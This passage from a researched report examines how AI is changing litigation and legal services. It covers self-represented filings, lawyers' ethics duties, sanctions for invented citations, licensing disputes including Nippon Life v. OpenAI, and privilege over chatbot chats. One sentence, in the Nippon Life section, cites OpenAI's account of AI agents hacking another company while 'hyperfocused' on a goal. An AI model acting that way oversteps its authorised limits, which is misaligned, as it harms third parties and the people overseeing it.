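| $10,000 to $20,000 | Sues alone | Sues alone |
| $20,000 to $22,500 | Hires a lawyer | Sues alone |
| Over $22,500 | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer |

If claims of every size are equally common, two-thirds of the additional self-represented plaintiffs in this example would not have sued before, and one-third would have hired a lawyer. New plaintiffs outnumber the clients lawyers lose whenever a plaintiff's chance of winning alone is less than half the chance with a lawyer, which seems likely in federal court. Small claims are probably more common than large ones, which would further increase the share of new plaintiffs.

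There is little direct evidence. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of AI-like complaints came from people whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. A few habitual litigants are therefore unlikely to be behind the rise. But the sample contains only self-represented plaintiffs, so someone who had previously sued through a lawyer would also look new.

The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the court fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Growth was therefore faster among people with at least some money, who are more plausible as former clients of lawyers. But a lawyer costs far more than the $405 filing fee, and the number of plaintiffs with waivers still rose by roughly 30%.

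### More work for judges and defence lawyers

A plaintiff without a lawyer can create work for the other side's lawyers. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports complaints from mortgage companies' lawyers about suits full of fabricated citations and long-debunked arguments. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess such claims early to control costs. These lawyers sell defence work, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but checking each citation does take time.

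According to Shah and Levy, self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI to write more motions too.

A rough calculation suggests that the rise in self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts has had little effect on demand for lawyers. The courts now get about 19,500 more of these plaintiffs a year than before ChatGPT. Suppose a third of them would otherwise have hired a lawyer for 60 hours each. Plaintiffs' lawyers would then lose 390,000 hours of work a year. If each of the other 13,000 suits took a defence lawyer 20 hours, defence lawyers would gain 260,000 hours. At 30 hours per suit, the gain would cancel the loss. In either case, the net change is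 the work of fewer than 100 full-time lawyers, in a country with more than 860,000. Many of the suits would take fewer than 20 hours, since courts often dismiss them early.

The pressure on judges is greater, because Congress fixes their number and interim guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions. By mid-2025, docket entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases were up 158% per court, because there were more cases and more activity in each. Yet cases were taking no longer to finish. Judges may be spending less time on each filing, or the delays may show up later.

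ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that some federal judges have called the rise in AI-assisted litigation by people without lawyers an "existential threat" to the judiciary. Colorado's chief federal magistrate judge expects civil filings there to double to 7,000 in 2026 and attributes the increase to immigration petitions as well as AI, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026).

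### State courts and other countries

State and local courts handle over 90% of US civil litigation, so the federal figures cover a small and unusually difficult part of the system. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, where the rules are simpler and fees are usually lower. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and California's small claims courts are a counterexample.

KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that a Stanford team found signs of AI writing in more than a third of civil suits filed in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection. This is about twice the federal figure for early 2026, but the researchers calibrated their own detection method for legal documents, and two counties in and around Silicon Valley are hardly typical. The result also doesn't show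 whether more people are suing without a lawyer.

Australia has had a similar surge. Its Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings involving self-represented people to judges in the year to June 2026, up from 477 a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026). The court's figures don't link the increase to AI. In Canada, British Columbia appeal judge Susan Griffin warned in October 2026 that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026).

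### Advice that never reaches a court

Most legal problems never become lawsuits. A tenant might ask ChatGPT whether a landlord can keep the deposit, send a letter based on the answer and get the money back. No court record would show this, and if the tenant would otherwise have paid a solicitor, the lost fee would be just as hard to detect.

Web traffic provides suggestive evidence. Legal Futures' *Practice-area searches to law firms fell 36% this summer* (2026) presents figures for law-firm websites in Britain and Ireland from MLT Digital, a marketing agency with a commercial interest in the subject. Google clicks from searches for an area of law fell 35.8% compared with the summer of 2025, while clicks from searches for a firm by name barely changed. Google now puts an AI-written answer above the results for 49 of the 75 common legal searches that the agency tracks.

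Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean fewer clients, because someone who reads Google's summary of divorce law and closes the page may never have intended to hire anyone. In family law, searches about divorce and separation brought firms 12.9% fewer clicks, but searches for a solicitor brought 3.2% more. Enquiries through the firms' websites, which are closer to paid work, fell 13.4%. That could mean the firms lost business, but some people may have phoned instead, and the agency doesn't report how many enquiries turned into paying clients in either year.

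## What lawyers must do when they use AI

A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for it, even if software wrote the first draft. The main US guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) published in July 2024. The ABA writes model rules of conduct but can't discipline lawyers. Each state adopts its own version of the rules, and state authorities enforce it. Opinion 512 applies the existing rules to AI, and later guidance often does the same. For example, the Alabama State Bar wrote in a 2026 opinion that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers.

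### The duties in Opinion 512

Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, says competence requires a "reasonable understanding" of the AI tool, or help from someone who has it. One of State Farm's outside lawyers lacked that understanding. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, she wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings.

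The ABA wants lawyers to get a client's informed consent before they put the client's secrets into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Suppose the manufacturer with the faulty parts tells its lawyer on a call how much it would pay to settle, and an AI tool transcribes the call. If the vendor keeps the transcript, the company has lost some control over that number. The Law for Lawyers Today (2026) reports that the New York City Bar Association has issued an opinion on such tools, and warns that they can compromise confidentiality and legal privilege.

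Lawyers must also tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks, or if the output, such as a forecast of how a lawsuit will end, will influence an important decision. Poor communication from clients can cause trouble too. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former lawyer, got three fake cases from Google's Bard chatbot and passed them to his own attorney, who cited them in court. Each man had apparently expected the other to check them, according to a database of court decisions about AI errors kept by Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

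Under the duty of candour, lawyers must not make false statements to a court and must correct any they have made. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer named Crabill discovered fake citations before a hearing, didn't tell the judge, and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days, with probation replacing the rest.

The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure people follow them. In Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers in December 2025, fined them and ordered an audit of all their past filings. Charlotin notes that the court found five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI.

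Guidance published since 2024 covers more autonomous tools. California's state bar updated its guidance for AI agents in May 2026. Under the update, lawyers can't delegate legal judgment and must manually review any filing an agent produces, according to Internet for Lawyers. A New York City Bar committee wants the ABA's model rules to include a national AI framework, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

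### Billing for 15 minutes of drafting

The sixth duty is to charge a reasonable fee. Suppose a lawyer who bills $600 an hour used to spend three hours drafting a complaint and charge $1,800. With AI, the draft takes 15 minutes. The lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the time saved. The ABA uses nearly the same example in its opinion.

| Time spent checking | Billable time | Bill | Client's saving |
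|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $300 | $1,500 |
| 45 minutes | 1 hour | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 hour 45 minutes | 2 hours | $1,200 | $600 |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours | $1,800 | None |

Almost everyone agrees that an hourly bill must reflect the time actually worked. In October 2026 the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guidelines tell lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Consistent with this, Ropes & Gray does not bill clients for its associates' AI training.

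Fixed fees are more contentious. If the lawyer quoted $1,800 for the complaint and finishes it in an hour, the ABA thinks charging the full amount may be unreasonable. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, accepts the limit on hourly bills but calls the limit on alternative fees potentially troubling. He was writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to law firms and has an interest in those firms profiting from them. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* also says the opinion "misfires" on fees.

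Virginia has taken the opposite position. In November 2025, the state's highest court approved a state bar opinion that The Daily Record (2025) had contrasted with the ABA's. *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (Supreme Court of Virginia, 2025) says that charging the same fixed fee with and without AI is not automatically unreasonable. Time is only one factor in a reasonable fee, and others include the skill the work requires, the result and the lawyer's experience. Using AI well may take more skill, because the lawyer has to know when the output is wrong. The opinion also argues that lawyers shouldn't have to give up all the benefit of working faster if clients still get value, and that the market may bring prices down over time.

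The argument about skill is weak for a routine complaint, since 45 minutes of checking doesn't obviously take three times the skill of drafting by hand. The market argument is better, but it depends on clients knowing that the work now takes less time, and most corporate clients don't know whether their firms use AI. Virginia partly addresses this by requiring lawyers to explain their fees, and it notes that a client may need a fuller explanation when AI has greatly reduced the hours.

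The ABA's position on fixed fees could also slow the move away from hourly billing. If a firm has to cut its fixed fees when AI saves time, it has less reason to switch. It can instead raise its hourly rate, as firms have been doing, provided the total fee is reasonable.

Fixed fees give law firms a financial reason to check drafts as little as they can get away with. A lawyer who bills by the hour is paid for time spent checking, but under a fixed fee every extra hour comes out of the firm's profit.

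### False citations from Mata to November 2026

Mata v. Avianca is still the most famous case of an AI error in law. Two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and Judge Kevin Castel wrote in June 2023 that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts have since quoted that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

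All but the last three sanctions below come from Charlotin's database and from Vaquill, a legal data company that has read many of the orders. The last three come from Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* and *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian Lawyer Barred for Two Years From Representing Applicants* (2026).

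| Date | Case or court | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mata v. Avianca, New York | $5,000 |
| March 2024 | Grant v. City of Long Beach, Ninth Circuit | Court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon | $110,204 |
| February 2026 | Fletcher v. Experian, Fifth Circuit | $2,500 |
| June 2026 | Lnu v. Blanche, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
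| October 2026 | Federal court, New York | Nearly $39,000, after the judge had ended the case as a sanction |
| November 2026 | Federal court, Delaware | $3,000 sanctions against two of three lawyers |
| November 2026 | European Court of Human Rights | Two years' exclusion from that court |

Lawyers who try to hide the error tend to make things worse. In Couvrette, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called this a cover-up. The judges in Fletcher and Lnu suggested they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about the error. In Delaware, the lawyer who escaped a fine was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

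Lawyers have also made these mistakes with specialised tools. In a Sixth Circuit case in April 2026, counsel admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the database's entries for US lawyers. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers.

Fines are typically small. Among entries for US lawyers that include a dollar amount, the median is $3,000, which a lawyer charging $600 an hour bills in five hours. Losing the right to practise is a much bigger threat. A lawyer who bills 1,800 hours a year would lose about 440 hours to a 90-day suspension like Crabill's.

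### How common are they?

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The most detailed breakdown is for the United States, where Vaquill counted 1,492 entries on 12 October.

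| US entries, 12 October 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented people | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as expert witnesses | about 20 | 1% |

The lawyers' entries rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that in Canada, self-represented people account for 83% of the decisions examined, and most cases end with a warning or no recorded sanction.

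The number of new cases worldwide may now be falling. Charlotin has logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. He mostly credits better AI models, which is plausible, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712 around the end of 2025. The current total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 of them since then. Similar additions could easily erase the drop from the second quarter to the third.

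The database also can't give an error rate. It covers decisions in which a judge discussed the problem, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed and doesn't count the AI-assisted filings that were fine. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", even though he offers an automated citation checker and would have more to gain from making the problem sound worse.

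Sobel, Liu and Park looked for false citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One explanation they offer is that people are bad at citing cases too. If lawyers already mistyped many citations, a few thousand invented ones would hardly show in the total. The data also exclude 2026, when judges wrote more than half of the decisions in Charlotin's database.

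### Certificates, disclosure and the English courts

Some US judges want lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its work, but the requirements vary by court. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule for everyone who files there, including people without lawyers, but decided against it. The rule would have required them to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the text for accuracy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). In Lnu, the Ninth Circuit required certification for two years, but only from the firm it was punishing.

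A lawyer who signs a federal court filing is already responsible for its contents, so a certificate about AI use adds little, though it might remind a hurried lawyer to check. It is also becoming harder to certify honestly that no AI was involved, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

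English courts rely on lawyers' existing duties to govern their use of AI. In June 2025, in Ayinde v Haringey, the High Court warned that lawyers who put fake cases before a court risk referral to their regulator and, in serious cases, contempt proceedings. It referred the lawyers in the cases before it to their regulators, the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board.

The problem continued after the warning. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI errors, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had made up. Barrister Matthew Lee's broader count, which includes suspected cases and covers the whole UK, reached 100 in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination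 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

### What checking costs

Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves, but nobody seems to have measured how much for practising lawyers. The closest evidence is the trial in which law students finished most tasks 12% to 37% faster with AI. Their times include any checking they chose to do. But the students didn't risk losing a licence over a mistake, so a cautious lawyer might check more and save less time.

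Even before AI, partners had to correct associates' drafts, so only the extra checking that an AI draft needs reduces the saving.

Some checks are quick. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a free tool that developers can use to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. The tool catches invented cases, but not real cases that don't support the argument. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, and a lawyer has to know the case to find that mistake.

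Here is a made-up example for a brief with 30 citations.

| Check | How | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does each case exist? | Automatic lookup | 5 minutes |
| Has a later court overturned it? | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | 15 minutes |
| Does it support the point? | A lawyer reads the passage, at 5 minutes each | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Does the argument help the client? | A lawyer who knows the case | 1 hour |
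| Total | | 3 hours 50 minutes |

If the brief took ten hours by hand and takes half an hour to draft with AI and 3 hours 50 minutes to check, the lawyer saves 5 hours 40 minutes. If a second AI model reads the cited passages and sends the lawyer only the five doubtful ones, checking falls to 1 hour 45 minutes and the whole brief takes 2 hours 15 minutes.

Professional rules may determine whether lawyers can take that shortcut. The ABA wrote in Opinion 512 that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, so lawyers could check less as the tools improve. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter, holding that the lawyer it excluded should have checked every AI-generated reference against an authoritative source. California's requirement of manual review is also hard to reconcile with letting a model do the reading. Under the stricter approach, lawyers would keep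 about two hours of work per brief in this example, even if the second model made fewer mistakes than they did.

Supervision rules guarantee work for some lawyers, but they don't set how many, because one lawyer can take responsibility for more briefs if each takes less time. The rules don't require firms to employ associates or paralegals. Paralegals could do some of the citation checking under a lawyer's supervision, though the easiest part is already automated.

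Lawyers also face less pressure to check AI's output when the work isn't going to court. An opposing lawyer may look up every case in a brief, but nobody has the same reason to look for a clause that an AI agent missed in a lease. The client might not discover the mistake for years, if ever. Charlotin's database covers only court and tribunal decisions, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Could lawyers have a duty to use AI?

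The ABA suggested in Opinion 512 that lawyers might one day have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently, which Foley & Lardner called a "surprising prognostication". The argument is that competence depends on what a reasonable lawyer would do, and that changes with technology. If AI reliably found dangerous clauses that associates missed, a lawyer who refused to use it would expose the client to avoidable risk. The lawyer might also be overcharging, because a bill for three hours of work by hand could become unreasonable if most lawyers did the same job in one.

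In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But common use doesn't show that a lawyer who works without AI is incompetent.

Critics doubt the tools are ready. Cathy Gellis, in Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), questions whether lawyers' use of AI complies with the conduct rules. It would be odd to require lawyers to use a tool that needs this much supervision for work they can do well without it. Some clients also forbid AI, so a general duty to use it would conflict with their instructions.

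The case for requiring lawyers to use AI is strongest for narrow tasks where AI has already beaten people, as it did on legal research in Vals AI's October 2025 test. A requirement to run a second search with AI before filing would be fairly easy to justify and would add a little work. A duty to draft with AI would be much harder to justify while the best model fails nearly three-quarters of the tasks on Harvey's benchmark. It would also reduce demand for lawyers more, because firms that now bill for drafting by hand would lose most of those hours.

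## Who may provide legal services

Professional duties apply only to people who have a law licence. Separate laws forbid everyone else from practising law, and those laws may determine whether a chatbot can replace a lawyer or only assist one.

US states ban the unauthorised practice of law, which means providing legal services without the required licence. Each state has its own definition of legal practice. The complaint in a lawsuit by Nippon Life (2026), a US insurer, quotes a 1933 Illinois Supreme Court definition that covers preparing court papers, managing a case for a client, drafting "legal instruments of all kinds" and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Illinois courts can punish unauthorised practice as contempt.

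*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) points out that people may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not do the legal work for them. Paralegals can do legal work because a lawyer supervises them and is responsible for the result.

### Legal information and legal advice

Anyone may publish general information about the law. Applying the law to one person's facts usually counts as legal advice, which requires a licence. Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's $1,800 deposit in an invented state where landlords must return deposits within 30 days. A chatbot might give any of these answers.

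| Answer | Likely category |
|---|---|
| "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days." | Information |
| "Here is a standard demand letter with blanks to fill in." | Usually information |
| "Your landlord missed the deadline and can't charge you for the cleaning." | Advice |
| "Here is a completed court claim for your $1,800." | Advice and drafting |

An ordinary website can give only the first two answers because it doesn't have the tenant's facts. A chatbot can give all four in a few minutes as the tenant adds details. In 1967 New York's highest court let a non-lawyer sell a guide to avoiding probate, largely because the author wasn't advising any particular reader. That reasoning does little to protect a company whose chatbot bases its answers on a particular tenant's lease.

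The company could program its chatbot to stop at the second answer. But the tenant would then have to work out whether the cleaning charge was lawful, which is probably what they needed help with.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Nippon Life's lawsuit is one of the first over whether an AI company practises law when its chatbot helps someone with a case. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the chatbot said he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which ChatGPT had drafted.

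A judge rejected the motion about three weeks later, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to reopen the lawsuit. She continued to file papers and added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. By the insurer's counts, Dela Torre made close to 90 filings in the two cases with ChatGPT's help, and one filing cited a case that doesn't exist.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence, interfering with a settlement and aiding an abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

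OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT is "a helpful tool and research aid" and that an insurer's frustration at defending a lawsuit doesn't make OpenAI liable, RTÉ reports. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon Life replies that the relevant intent belongs to OpenAI, which trained the model. The insurer also cites OpenAI's account of how AI agents hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

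The argument about intent mostly concerns the interference and abuse claims. For the licensing claim, the choice of statute may matter more. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon Life sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. If the court dismisses the claim, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law.

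Nippon Life is also an odd plaintiff under a law meant to protect clients, since it was Dela Torre's opponent. She has described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her. But the story illustrates the case for licensing, because her lawyer gave her correct advice that she didn't want to hear. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, quoted in Law360, says legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that", which she thinks AI is bad at.

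In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's terms to prohibit using it for tailored legal advice. The new terms didn't necessarily change the chatbot's answers, and AI-written text became more common in federal complaints in early 2026.

The suit was still pending in October 2026. If OpenAI lost, it might make ChatGPT refuse questions about a user's own case. Some people would then probably hire lawyers instead, but many of those who now sue without a lawyer would not have hired one anyway.

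### New York's bill on chatbot advice

New York legislators have proposed a rule specifically for chatbots. An early version, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have barred companies from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if it came from an unlicensed person. The Senate's version would also have covered the unauthorised practice of law and let users sue for their losses, according to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. Warning users that they were talking to a machine would not have protected the company.

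In January 2026, a New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February, StateScoop reported. The law firm Dechert warned that the bill could expose some companies to more liability than similar laws elsewhere, because it covered many professions and let users sue directly.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill would have left courts to guess where lawful information ended and unauthorised practice began. Courts already have that problem with human advisers, but the bill would have made the uncertainty more expensive for AI companies, since every misjudged answer could have led to a lawsuit. A cautious company would probably have blocked many lawful answers too.

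Legislators narrowed the bill in May 2026. The amended text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would forbid companies from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate a real or fictitious lawyer or other licensed professional. The amendment removed users' right to sue and would instead let the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A company would break this rule if it knowingly let its chatbot invent a bar number for itself, but probably not if the chatbot drafted the tenant's letter without posing as a lawyer.

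The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June and had got no further by September, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this year, its sponsors will have to start again in January.

In November, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she thought the bill was too broad and might conflict with free-speech protections, because it also covered artistic content. The same objection could apply to a general ban on chatbot advice. It is weaker against a ban on impersonation, but such a ban would do little to protect lawyers from competition.

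### Who may own a law firm

Even an AI company that hires licensed lawyers faces limits on selling legal services in the United States, because nearly every state forbids non-lawyers to own a share of a law firm or take a cut of its fees. The usual justification is that outside owners might push lawyers to put profit ahead of their clients. The ban also makes it harder for firms to raise money for software, because they can't sell shares to outside investors. A common workaround is to pair a lawyer-owned law firm with a technology company that charges the firm for software and services.

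Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021. It now licenses firms that non-lawyers can own wholly or partly, called "alternative business structures", and had approved more than 100 by spring 2025. One, approved that February, belongs to the accountancy firm KPMG, which planned to handle large volumes of routine legal work such as companies' contracts. An Arizona licence doesn't override other states' rules, so KPMG still needs locally licensed lawyers or a partner firm for much of its legal work elsewhere.

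Utah began a supervised programme, often called a sandbox, in 2020. It went further than Arizona by also allowing approved businesses to use non-lawyers or software to give legal advice. The state tightened its entry rules in 2024, and the number of participants fell from a peak of about 40 to roughly a dozen in 2025.

Both states have recorded few complaints of harm, which is some evidence that outside owners do not ruin the quality of legal work. But complaints are a poor measure of bad advice, because a client who loses a case may never learn that a better lawyer would have won it. A stronger test would be for independent lawyers to review a sample of files from these businesses and from ordinary firms.

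### Garfield.Law in England

English law reserves much less work for lawyers. Reserved activities include conducting litigation, speaking for someone in court and preparing certain property and probate documents. Anyone may charge for other legal advice, so a chatbot could give the first three answers about the deposit without breaking a licensing law. Non-lawyers have been able to own English law firms for more than a decade.

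Garfield.Law needed authorisation because it helps businesses conduct litigation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved it as the first English law firm to provide its services through AI. Its software can take a business through the small claims process for unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a reminder letter to the trial.

The regulator barred the software from suggesting case law, because it might invent cases, and required it to get the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

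This arrangement gives clients someone to hold responsible for mistakes and an insurer to compensate them, although a few solicitors could be responsible for thousands of similar debt letters. There is little public evidence on Garfield's error rate, so it is too early to say whether its clients are as safe as those of an ordinary firm.

### Can the other side read the chats?

People can usually keep what they tell a lawyer secret, but what they type into a chatbot may end up in court. US law has two main protections against disclosure. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

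In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's chats with Claude. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents from his home.

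Rakoff rejected the privilege claim mainly because Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that Heppner hadn't been seeking legal advice from Claude, and that the chats weren't confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties. Heppner later shared the reports with his lawyers, but that didn't make them privileged. The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own, and Rakoff reads that doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking.

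Other judges have been more willing to protect chats with AI.

| Case, all 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Warner v. Gilbarco (February) | Federal, Michigan | The plaintiff's AI use was protected work product |
| Morgan v. V2X | Federal, Colorado | Using AI did not waive work-product protection |
| Tate v. Legacy (June) | Texas Business Court | ChatGPT conversations were protected work product |
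| Assini v. Hayward (June) | New York state court | The other side could not have a litigant's entire ChatGPT account |

The court in Warner compared using AI to other ways of preparing a case, according to Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge in Tate read the conversations privately, then agreed with the rulings in Warner and Morgan rather than the one in Heppner. Jones Walker notes that the Assini ruling came a day later.

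The main disagreement is about what counts as giving up secrecy. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* explains the Texas court's view that a party usually loses work-product protection by showing material to an opponent, or by making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Typing material into ChatGPT does neither. Texas Lawbook adds that email and cloud storage providers have privacy terms much like a chatbot's, so under Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality, almost nothing written on a computer would be protected.

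The Texas court contrasted its work-product rule, which protects material prepared "by or for a party", with a federal standard that requires a lawyer's direction. But the federal rule for civil cases has nearly the same wording as the Texas rule, so people in civil lawsuits have a better argument for protection than Heppner did in a criminal case.

Texas Lawbook points out that the court in Tate didn't address privilege, and Rakoff's main reason for rejecting it, that a chatbot isn't a lawyer, would apply to any AI product however strict its privacy terms. Work-product protection covers only material prepared for litigation, so a business owner who asks ChatGPT how to get out of a partnership may have no protection if nobody was considering a lawsuit yet.

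Uploading a lawyer's advice to a chatbot is even riskier. Rakoff wrote that Heppner would have waived any privilege in what his lawyers told him by sharing it with Claude. By that reasoning, Dela Torre waived the privilege in her lawyer's email when she asked ChatGPT about it.

Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. A company with in-house lawyers can easily arrange that, but a tenant without a lawyer can't. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and argues that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. The ruling also gives people who want to keep information confidential a good reason to call a lawyer before using a chatbot, though they might pay for only an hour of advice.

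### Does licensing protect clients or lawyers?

Supporters of licensing argue that clients can't judge legal advice for themselves, since someone who needs help writing a motion can't tell whether it is hopeless. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the state's licensing law as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A licensed lawyer also owes duties to the client and can lose the right to practise.

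Critics reply that licensing protects lawyers' income and leaves many people without help. Rules in the United States were once less strict. In 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and in 1851 Indiana gave it to every voter. Kalish describes how lawyers later faced competition from corporations doing legal work outside the courtroom, a kind of competition that the 1917 Illinois law banned. The New York lawyers who supported the chatbot bill may want to protect the public, but they would also benefit from having fewer competitors.

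Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Suppose 100 tenants each have a valid claim to an $1,800 deposit, and only ten would hire a lawyer. If a chatbot helps 60 of the 100 get their money back and misleads the other 40, a ban would leave most of these tenants worse off, even if the lawyers won all ten of their cases. Restrictions are easier to justify when a wrong answer can lead to someone losing their home or the right to stay in the country, particularly if free human help is available.

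For low-value claims, making companies pay for the harm their chatbots cause seems better than banning advice. New York's original bill included a right to compensation but tied that right to a ban. Garfield is closer to the first approach because it may do the work as long as someone is accountable for it.

### The work that licensing shields

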